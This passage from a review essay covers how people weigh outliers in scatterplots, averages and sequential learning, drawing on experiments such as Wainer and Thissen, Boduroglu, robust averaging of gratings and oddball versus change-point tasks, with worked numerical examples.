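Other researchers have found that people discount outliers without being warned about them. Bobko and Karren (1979) and Meyer, Taieb and Flascher (1997) asked people to estimate correlations from scatterplots. Later papers summarise their results differently. Ciccione and colleagues write that people failed to reject outliers fully. Zhang, He and Bhatia (2022), in *Information sampling explains Bayesian learners’ biases in correlation judgment*, write that people underestimate the effect of outliers, and Boduroglu (2023), in *Processing Scatterplots*, writes that people typically disregard or minimise it. These summaries are compatible if outliers influenced people's estimates, but less than they influenced the calculated correlation.

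Wainer and Thissen (1979) made the strongest case for human judgement in *On the Robustness of a Class of Naive Estimators*. They gave packets of scatterplots, each with 50 or 100 points, to 38 graduate students in an introductory statistics course and projected four examples with known correlations for reference. Unknown to the students, 10% or 20% of the points in some plots came from a second distribution that had no correlation and was twice as spread out.

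Such points can greatly lower a calculated correlation. If the main points have a correlation of 0.9, the expected correlation falls to about 0.62 when the wider points make up 10% of the data, and to 0.45 when they make up 20%. The students' average estimate stayed much closer to 0.9 than the calculated correlation did, and closer than two statistical measures designed to resist outliers. Wainer and Thissen conclude that when a researcher's visual estimate differs from the calculated correlation, the visual estimate is more likely to be right.

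That goes further than their experiment supports. The averages left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers, and individual estimates varied a lot, especially when there was no correlation. More importantly, the extra points could only weaken a correlation. The students never judged a plot in which a few outliers created a correlation that the other points didn't have, as the 21-letter surname does. The experiment showed that people can see a real trend through noise, but it didn't test whether they can recognize a false one.

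Boduroglu tested outliers that strengthen a correlation. Students saw 20 points on unlabelled axes and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that "X and Y change together". Half the plots had an outlier that followed the trend of the other points but was 2.5 to 3 standard deviations away from them on both axes. The table shows the average ratings.

| Experiment | What was equal in the two kinds of plot | Without an outlier | With an outlier |
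|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (106 people) | Correlation of all points, moderate | 53.6 | 46.6 |
| 2 (114 people) | Correlation of all points, weak | 50.2 | 44.6 |
| 3 (108 people) | Correlation without the outlier, moderate | 52.0 | 56.9 |

If people had given the outlier full weight, their ratings in the first two experiments should have been about the same with and without it. If they had ignored it, their ratings in the third experiment should have been about the same with and without it. Neither happened, so people must have given the outlier some weight, but less than it has in the calculated correlation. In the third experiment, the outlier also made people more willing to believe that one variable causes the other, raising agreement with the statement "X changes Y" from 50.5 to 57.8.

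Correll and Heer (2017), in *Regression by Eye*, found that outliers can make people's estimates of trend lines differ systematically from ordinary regression. Ciccione and colleagues take this to mean that people's lines fell between the ordinary regression line and one that excludes the outliers. Saydır and Boduroglu (2024), in *Comparing the effect of single outliers and outlier clusters on trend*, take it to mean that the outliers made no difference. On either reading, the outliers had less influence than they did in the flashed plots.

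### What might explain the conflict

The outliers in Correll and Heer's study formed a separate group, so people may have seen them as a second object and left them out. Saydır and Boduroglu tested this idea by asking people to draw trend lines through plots with either a single outlier or a cluster of outliers. Single outliers influenced the lines more than clusters did, whatever the strength and direction of the trend and the position of the outliers. In ordinary regression, by contrast, several outliers in the same place shift the line more than one does.

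But grouping can't explain all the results. Boduroglu's students gave reduced weight to a single outlier, and the outliers in the flashed plots had more influence when there were more of them. Those outliers followed a common line but were mixed with the other dots, so they probably didn't look like a separate group.

Viewing time fits the results better, as the next table shows. In *Effects of outlier and familiar context in trend-line estimates in scatterplots* (2024), one of the studies in the table, participants drew trend lines after a brief look at each plot.

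| Study | Time to look | Outliers | Weight people gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciccione and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 0.1 seconds | One to four, around a second line | Full |
| *Effects of outlier and familiar context in trend-line estimates in scatterplots*, unlabelled plots | Brief | Single | Full |
| Wainer and Thissen | Plot in view while answering | 10% or 20% of the points, widely spread | Reduced |
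| Boduroglu | Plot in view while answering | Single, in line with the trend | Reduced |
| Correll and Heer | Slow inspection | Cluster | Reduced or none |

People who see a plot only briefly may fit a line to all the points, while people with more time may then discount the points that don't fit. Ciccione and colleagues similarly suggest that people extract a trend quickly and automatically, and that rejecting outliers is a later step that takes effort. But the studies differ in several other ways, and none of them showed people the same plots for different lengths of time.

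The distance of the outliers is a weaker explanation on its own. Earlier studies often used very distant outliers, the kind people rejected best in Experiment 3. But in Experiment 1, where people had no warning, the outliers' pull on the trend kept growing with distance. Distance seems to help people reject outliers only when they have a reason, or enough time, to consider leaving a point out.

The studies also differed in whether people estimated a slope or the strength of a correlation. People tend to draw lines that are too steep, but they underestimate correlations. When an outlier has inflated a correlation, a low estimate of it may therefore be partly due to this general tendency to underestimate.

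More time doesn't guarantee that people will notice outliers. *Task Matters When Scanning Data Visualizations* (Matzen, Divis and colleagues, 2020) showed 30 people scatterplots with two or four outliers, each at least four standard deviations from the trend. People could look at each plot for up to ten seconds and then described it from memory. When asked to describe the outliers, they left out at least one in half of the trials, although they may have seen some of the missing outliers and forgotten them. They reported an outlier that wasn't there in only 5% of trials, far fewer than with the flashed plots.

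### Where people look

Matzen and colleagues also tracked people's eye movements. People looked at the outliers much more when asked to describe them than when asked to describe the trend. Someone interested in the trend may therefore give an outlier little weight simply because they hardly look at it.

Zhang and colleagues built a model of correlation judgements on this idea. They showed 212 students scatterplots of 100 points for three seconds each and recorded where they looked. In their model, the viewer is a Bayesian who learns from the points near each place the eyes rest. In the first experiment, the eyes rested on six or seven places per plot. A point at a distance d from such a place receives the weight

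weight = α · e^(−βd²)

where α sets the overall weight and β sets how quickly it falls with distance. The model's prior for the slope was vague and centred on 0.45, the average correlation in the plots.

The students looked mostly at the middle of the cloud, and this alone can make a correlation seem too weak. The trend shows most clearly at the two ends, while the middle looks like a round blob. Take a simplified case in which the viewer looks only at the exact centre and the weights fall as e^(−d²/2), with d in standard deviations. For two normal variables with equal spreads, a true correlation r then looks like

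r / (2 − r²)

A correlation of 0.2 looks like 0.10, 0.5 looks like 0.29, and 0.9 looks like 0.76. The underestimate is largest for moderate correlations, as it was in the students' judgements. The full model, which used the recorded eye movements, also predicted much of the variation in errors between plots.

*Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment* extended this work in 2025 with four eye-tracking experiments on 421 people. The first used data that the researchers had manipulated, the second used real data, and the last two varied the display format. In all four, a Bayesian model learned from the points people looked at and predicted their judgements and errors with high accuracy. The researchers conclude that people learn optimally from the points they attend to, but make errors because they select those points in a biased way.

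The model is "optimal" only in a narrow sense, because it treats the points that people look at as a fair sample of the whole plot. An ideal agent would correct for having looked mostly at the middle.

This account implies that when data contain outliers, the trend people draw depends on where they look. To see how much difference this could make in the name sample, suppose a flat-prior agent with normal errors gives the first six people a weight of 1 and varies the weight of the seventh.

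| Weight of the person with the 21-letter surname | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.05 |

A viewer who never looks at the seventh person finds no trend, while one who keeps looking back at that person finds a very steep trend. Both may reason correctly from what they took in. The table also shows that halving an outlier's weight removes only about a third of the false slope.

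Biased looking could also help explain why viewing time matters. In a tenth of a second, people can't choose where to look, so an outlier should get about the same weight as an ordinary dot equally far from the centre. With a few seconds, they can concentrate on the middle of the cloud and give less weight to an outlier at the edge, even if they haven't judged it to be wrong. If this is what happens, people would discount a genuine extreme value just as readily as a typing error. Asking people to search for outliers might both raise the outliers' weight, by drawing attention to them, and lower it, by giving people a reason to leave them out.

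These ideas about outliers still need a direct test. Zhang and colleagues used normally distributed data with no planted outliers, and the later experiments were designed to explain general errors, such as the underestimation of correlations. A direct test would record people's eye movements on plots with and without a planted outlier, then check whether how long they look at the outlier predicts how much it changes their answers. It would also need to direct their gaze, for example by briefly highlighting some points, because people may look longer at a point they have already decided to take seriously.

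People's beliefs could affect both where they look and how they use what they see. *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* describes an earlier finding that people's eye movements predicted how much their beliefs distorted their estimates, but only during the first 1.5 seconds of viewing. In *Effects of outlier and familiar context in trend-line estimates in scatterplots*, people gave an outlier extra weight when the variables were familiar and the outlier fitted the trend. Knowing the subject can therefore make people more easily swayed by an outlier that supports what they expect.

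## When people discount extreme values and when they give them extra weight

The weight people give an outlier is hard to measure in a scatterplot, but psychologists can measure it more directly by asking people to judge a plain average. In these judgments, people often give values far from the middle less weight than the others, which is called robust averaging. In other tasks, especially when people compare or choose between options, they give extreme values extra weight.

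### Robust averaging

In *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* (2017), Li, Herce Castañón and colleagues showed 24 people a ring of eight striped patches, called gratings, around a central one. Participants said whether the average tilt of the ring was clockwise or anticlockwise of the central grating. Each person made 2,048 of these judgements, with feedback after each one. The tilts came from a normal distribution whose mean was 10° or 20° to one side of the central grating. All eight gratings were equally good evidence, so a perfect calculator would add up their tilts relative to the central grating and see which side of zero the total fell on.

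The researchers left out three people with low accuracy and worked out how much each grating influenced the answers of the other 21. Degree for degree, large tilts counted for less than small ones. A simple rule reproduces this pattern:

total = sum of sign(X) · |X|^k

Here X is a grating's tilt relative to the central one, and sign(X) is +1 for clockwise and −1 for anticlockwise. The rule adds up the tilts when k is 1 and compresses large tilts when k is below 1. With k = 0.5, a grating that tilts four times as far counts only twice as much. The k that best fitted people's answers was below 1 on average.

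Compression loses information, which can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose seven gratings tilt 4° anticlockwise and an eighth tilts 36° clockwise, so the average is 1° clockwise. With k = 0.5, each of the seven contributes −2 and the eighth contributes +6. The total is −8, so the rule gives anticlockwise instead of clockwise.

The rule discounts a grating according to how far its tilt is from the central grating's, which in this experiment marked the boundary between the two answers. It doesn't discount a grating for differing from the rest. If seven gratings tilt 16° clockwise and one tilts only 1°, the one at 1° is the odd one out, yet compression raises its influence from a sixteenth of each other grating's to a quarter.

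### Why losing information can help

Li and colleagues explain the habit by late noise, which is random disturbance that arises while the brain combines the tilts or afterwards. This noise in effect adds a random amount to the total. It can easily push a total near zero to the wrong side, but it is unlikely to do so when the total is large.

An observer could protect every total by amplifying all the tilts, but the brain presumably can't amplify without limit, so the observer has to choose which tilts to amplify most. The table compares compression (k = 0.5) with a plain sum that has the same average amplification from 0° to 45°. With tilts scaled so that 45° equals 1, multiplying the plain sum by 2/(1 + k), or 4/3, makes the two averages equal.

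| Tilt | Contribution with compression | Contribution to the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 18° | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 27° | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 36° | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Compression amplifies tilts of up to about 25° more than the plain sum does, and roughly four fifths of the tilts in the experiment were smaller than that. It therefore tends to move the total further from zero when the average tilt is small, which is when late noise reduces accuracy most. In the researchers' simulations, compression made answers more accurate when late noise was high. Its advantage over a plain sum with equal amplification disappeared when large tilts were as common as small ones.

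The participants' accuracy gave some support to this account. When the central grating changed on every trial, people with a lower k were more accurate, even on trials the researchers hadn't used to estimate k. When the grating stayed the same for a whole block, a lower k went with higher accuracy only among people with a lot of late noise. These are correlations among 21 people, so they don't show that compression caused the better performance.

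If Li and colleagues are right, people discounted the large tilts because of limits in their own processing. This differs from the reason for discounting extreme values when errors are heavy-tailed, because all of the gratings were reliable.

### Variety, time and order

People discount extreme values more in some sets than in others. In *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences*, Gibbs, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked 206 students whether sets of eight faces, ranging from angry to happy, were more positive or more negative on average. The researchers ranked the faces in each set and compared the influence of the middle four with that of the two at each end. The faces at the ends had clearly less influence in varied sets, but the researchers found no clear difference in sets with a third of the spread.

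Gibbs and colleagues suggest that people discount outlying faces when a set gives less consistent information. The reason may be simpler. Ranking labels four faces in every set as outlying, however alike the faces are, so the more uniform sets contained little to discount.

People need some idea of the average before they can discount an item for being far from it. *The Outlier Paradox* (Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the visual system first forms a rough average of all the items, then gives less weight to those far from it and averages again. A heavy-tailed model can compute its estimate in much the same way.

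In the first experiment, people saw 12 lines for a fifth of a second and then adjusted another line to show the average tilt. In half the trials, two of the lines tilted about 72° away from the rest. People discounted these outliers only partly. Their answers were closer to the average of the other ten lines than to the average of all 12, but less precise than in trials without outliers.

The researchers then covered the lines with a pattern after 50 to 500 milliseconds to stop people from processing them further. Outliers strongly biased the earliest answers but hardly affected the latest ones, which fits the suggestion that rejecting outliers in scatterplots takes time. But even after 50 milliseconds, answers were closer to the average of the ten similar lines. Some discounting may happen almost at once, or people may have missed some of the lines.

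When people see values one at a time, the weight they give an outlier depends on where it falls in the sequence. Yashiro and Motoyoshi (2020), in *Peak-at-end rule*, showed ten observers eight gratings in a row and asked which way they tilted on average. Compared with an ideal observer, the observers gave extreme tilts too little weight early in the sequence and too much near the end.

A model that keeps a leaky running total reproduced this result. In the versions that best fitted the observers, the old total shrank to 75% or 80% with each new grating, so the first grating ended up with 13% to 21% of the last one's influence. The model shrinks ordinary and extreme tilts by the same fraction, but extreme tilts have more influence to begin with, so they lose more when they come early and stand out more when they come late. An outlier can therefore dominate a judgement just because it came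 last, much as recent beads counted most for people who neglected base rates.

### When extreme values count for more

People can discount extreme values or give them extra weight, even when they see the same kinds of numbers. In *Over- and Underweighting of Extreme Values in Decisions from Sequential Samples*, Clarmann von Clarenau, Appelhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 586 people who saw sequences of four red and four blue numbers, at about three numbers per second. The numbers ran from 1 to 9 for half of the participants and from 100 to 900 for the rest. Some people said whether the average of all eight numbers was above or below the middle of the range, while others said whether the red or the blue numbers had the higher average.

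The researchers fitted a rule like the one for gratings, measuring each number from the middle of the range. The average k was 0.66 when people judged one average and 1.86 when they compared two. On the scale from 1 to 9, a 9 is four times as far from the middle as a 6. With these values of k, a 9 counts about 2.5 times as much as a 6 when people judge one average and about 13 times as much when they compare two.

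Whether middle values were more common than extreme ones made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the explanation of robust averaging by late noise, which works only if middle values are more common. Clarmann von Clarenau and colleagues also found a problem with how the earlier simulations limited amplification. The limit applied to the range of possible values, so when middle values were common, compression still used more amplification on a typical trial than the plain sum did. When they fixed the amplification within each trial instead, giving extremes extra weight always worked best under noise.

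They conclude that compressing extreme values helps people who have spare capacity, while giving those values extra weight helps people who can't process every value fully. Comparing two averages takes more effort per number, because a high red number supports red and a high blue number supports blue. Someone who can process only some of the numbers fully should concentrate on the most informative ones, such as the 1s and 9s.

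Consistent with this account, people whose decisions were noisier compressed the numbers more in the averaging task and exaggerated the extremes more in the comparison task. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict how much of a person's capacity a task will use, which makes it easy to explain either result after the fact. This explanation is much less well established than the difference between the two tasks.

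People also give extreme values extra weight in choices from experience, where they learn what each option pays by trying it. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch found that people remember extreme outcomes too readily and give them too much weight when choosing. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that overweighting extreme outcomes can be a good use of a limited number of samples.

Giving extreme outcomes extra weight might help people make better decisions. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000, for an average loss of about $5. Someone who recalls ten outcomes at random has a 90% chance of remembering no losses, and will then accept the gamble. Someone who recalls extreme outcomes more readily will probably remember a loss and refuse. They will overestimate how often losses happen but make the right choice. If the prize were $15, the gamble would gain nearly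 $5 on average, and the same bias could lead them to turn down a good bet.

People don't always give important extremes extra weight, though. Payzan and Woodford (2021) describe "outlier blindness", in which people perceive extreme outcomes as less extreme than they are and so neglect the risk of rare, large losses. Pink argues in *Outlier Neglect* that people focus on averages even when only the best case matters. A company that tests several malaria drugs needs one excellent drug, and the average performance of the others matters little.

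### Predicting from a sample with an outlier

Dannals and Oppenheimer (2017), in *Lay Understanding of Outliers*, gave people samples such as one week's train delays (5, 54, 2, 0 and 3 minutes) and asked them to predict the average delay for the following week. The five delays average 12.8 minutes, or 2.5 without the longest one. In a second task, people estimated the average price of a textbook from six prices. About 200 people did each task.

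The researchers varied the longest delay from 6 to 54 minutes. Each extra minute raises the average of five delays by 0.2 minutes, but it raised people's highest guesses (the 90th percentile) by 0.31 minutes, so these people gave the outlier extra weight. The lowest guesses (the 10th percentile) didn't rise at all. Dannals and Oppenheimer estimate that about 10% of people gave outliers extra weight and another 10% always ignored them. On average, people began to discount the longest delay while it was still fairly moderate, but they never discounted it completely.

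The researchers compared people with statistical tests for outliers. One such test, for normally distributed data, divides the gap between the two largest values by the range of the sample. For the delays above, this gives (54 − 5)/(54 − 0), or 0.91, so a single gap covers nearly the whole range. The published paper, *How people deal with ... outliers*, reports that people's discounting resembled tests designed for normal distributions even when the data were not normal. Such tests can be too strict for trains, because most delays are short but a few are very long, and a delay of 54 minutes may be genuine.

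Even a genuine outlier may deserve less than an equal share of the weight in a small sample. Suppose one train in 50 is 54 minutes late and the others are 2.5 minutes late on average, so the true average is about 3.5 minutes. If a sample of five happens to include one 54-minute delay and the other four average 2.5 minutes, the sample average is 12.8. Ignoring the outlier gives 2.5, which is much closer to the true average. The best estimate would give the long delay a fiftieth of the weight instead of a fifth. But five delays aren't enough to tell how rare it is, so that knowledge has to come from a prior.

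### Noise or change

In the cases so far, the quantity people were estimating stayed the same. If it can change, a surprising value may be the first sign that it has, and discounting that value would be a serious mistake.

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) studied this with a video game. A hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball at a time, and players placed a shield where they expected the next ball to land. In "oddball" blocks, the cannon's aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a ball landed at a random place regardless of the aim. In "change-point" blocks, the aim stayed fixed for a while and then jumped to a new direction.

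A simplified example shows what a Bayesian player should do. Suppose the player's belief about the aim has a standard deviation of 5° and balls scatter around the aim with a standard deviation of 10°. The weight on an ordinary new ball is then 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. Suppose too that each ball has a 15% chance of being an oddball or of following a jump, depending on the block, and can then land anywhere on the circle. If a ball lands at a distance d from the expected place, and p is the resulting probability that something unusual happened, the player should move the shield by

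oddball block: (1 − p) · 0.2d

change-point block: (1 − p) · 0.2d + p · d

| Distance from the expected place | Chance that something unusual happened | Move in an oddball block | Move in a change-point block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2% | 2.0° | 2.2° |
| 20° | 6% | 3.7° | 5.0° |
| 30° | 33% | 4.0° | 14.0° |
| 40° | 89% | 0.9° | 36.5° |
| 60° | Nearly 100% | 0.0° | 60.0° |

The two blocks call for similar responses to small surprises but opposite responses to large ones. In an oddball block, the player should ignore a ball that lands 60° away, just as the agent that doubted a whole sample ignored a very steep slope. In a change-point block, the player should abandon the old belief and move the shield all the way to where the ball landed.

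People behaved broadly like this. Surprise made them learn more in change-point blocks and less in oddball blocks, although individuals varied a lot. The researchers also recorded the P300, a brain response that peaks a few tenths of a second after a surprising event. It was larger after both kinds of surprise, but a larger P300 predicted more learning in change-point blocks and less in oddball blocks. The P300 seems to reflect surprise itself, while what people know about the situation determines whether they learn more or less from it. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal for pupil dilation in a task where people predicted colours.

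In the colour task, the instructions told people which kind of block they were in. Without those instructions, people can't tell from a single surprising observation whether it was a one-off oddball or a lasting change, but they often can from the next observation. If the next ball also lands about 60° away, the aim has probably moved, but if it lands back near the old place, the surprise was probably an oddball. A person who sees one small scatterplot gets no next observation and has to rely on prior knowledge.

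If an aim drifts gradually but never jumps, a learner should correct by the same fraction of the miss whether it is large or small. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* compared gradual drift with sudden changes in two experiments and found that people adapt their learning to the kind of change.

People sometimes abandon earlier evidence too readily. Meijer, Barumerli and Baumgartner (2025), in *How relevant is the prior?*, analysed data from 29 people who followed a series of sounds and lights along a semicircle and predicted where the next one would appear. The source had a 15% chance of jumping before each one. As Bayes' rule requires, people relied less on earlier positions when the latest one was far from them. Overall, though, they relied on earlier positions too little. A Bayesian model matched most participants' predictions only when its jump probability was set much higher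 than 15%.

Meijer and colleagues think people put little trust in their earlier evidence, perhaps to avoid large errors after a jump. They doubt the more obvious explanation, that people overestimate how often the world changes. Someone who did so should have attributed less of the scatter to noise, but the noise levels that best fitted people's answers were about right. Someone who expected another jump at any moment should also have kept their predictions near the centre of the arc, and people didn't do this.

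This result differs from that of the scatterplot experiment, in which people gave new data less weight than the informed agent did, probably because the participants' priors were different. The scatterplot participants relied on years of everyday life and had no reason to think that the relationship between, say, income and education had just changed. Meijer and colleagues' participants had priors from the last few sounds and lights, and they knew the source could jump. How people learn about a changing situation also matters. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, Weiss, Chambon and colleagues found that people treated the same changeable environment as more stable when they learned about it from the outcomes of their own actions instead of from cues.

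### Which features of a task matter

The evidence is strongest for the effect of possible change, because the same people responded to surprise in opposite ways in different kinds of block. The evidence for a difference between judging one average and comparing two is also convincing, because it comes from a large experiment that varied the task separately from the range and distribution of the numbers.

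| Feature of the task | Extreme values tend to get less weight | Extreme values tend to get more weight |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Judge one average | Compare two averages, or choose from experience |
| Variety | The other values already vary a lot | No clear evidence |
| Order | The extreme value comes early | The extreme value comes last |
| Possible change | Surprises are one-off errors | Surprises signal a lasting change |

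The table leaves out stakes because there is little evidence on them. The experiments on gratings, lines, faces and numbers were not designed to compare high stakes with low ones. The findings on money are mixed. People give extreme outcomes too much weight when they choose from experience, but too little in studies of outlier blindness.

Stakes should affect what people do about an extreme value more than what they believe about the average. A commuter who correctly expects an average delay of 3.5 minutes may still take an earlier train on exam day, because a 54-minute delay could make them miss the exam. An observer who saw only that choice might wrongly conclude that the commuter overestimates how often trains are late.

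These features can also have opposite effects. An investor comparing two funds might give one terrible month extra weight because the task is a comparison, discount it because both funds vary a lot, or treat it as a sign that one fund has changed. The experiments mostly varied one or two of these features at a time, so they don't show which would have the most influence when they conflict.
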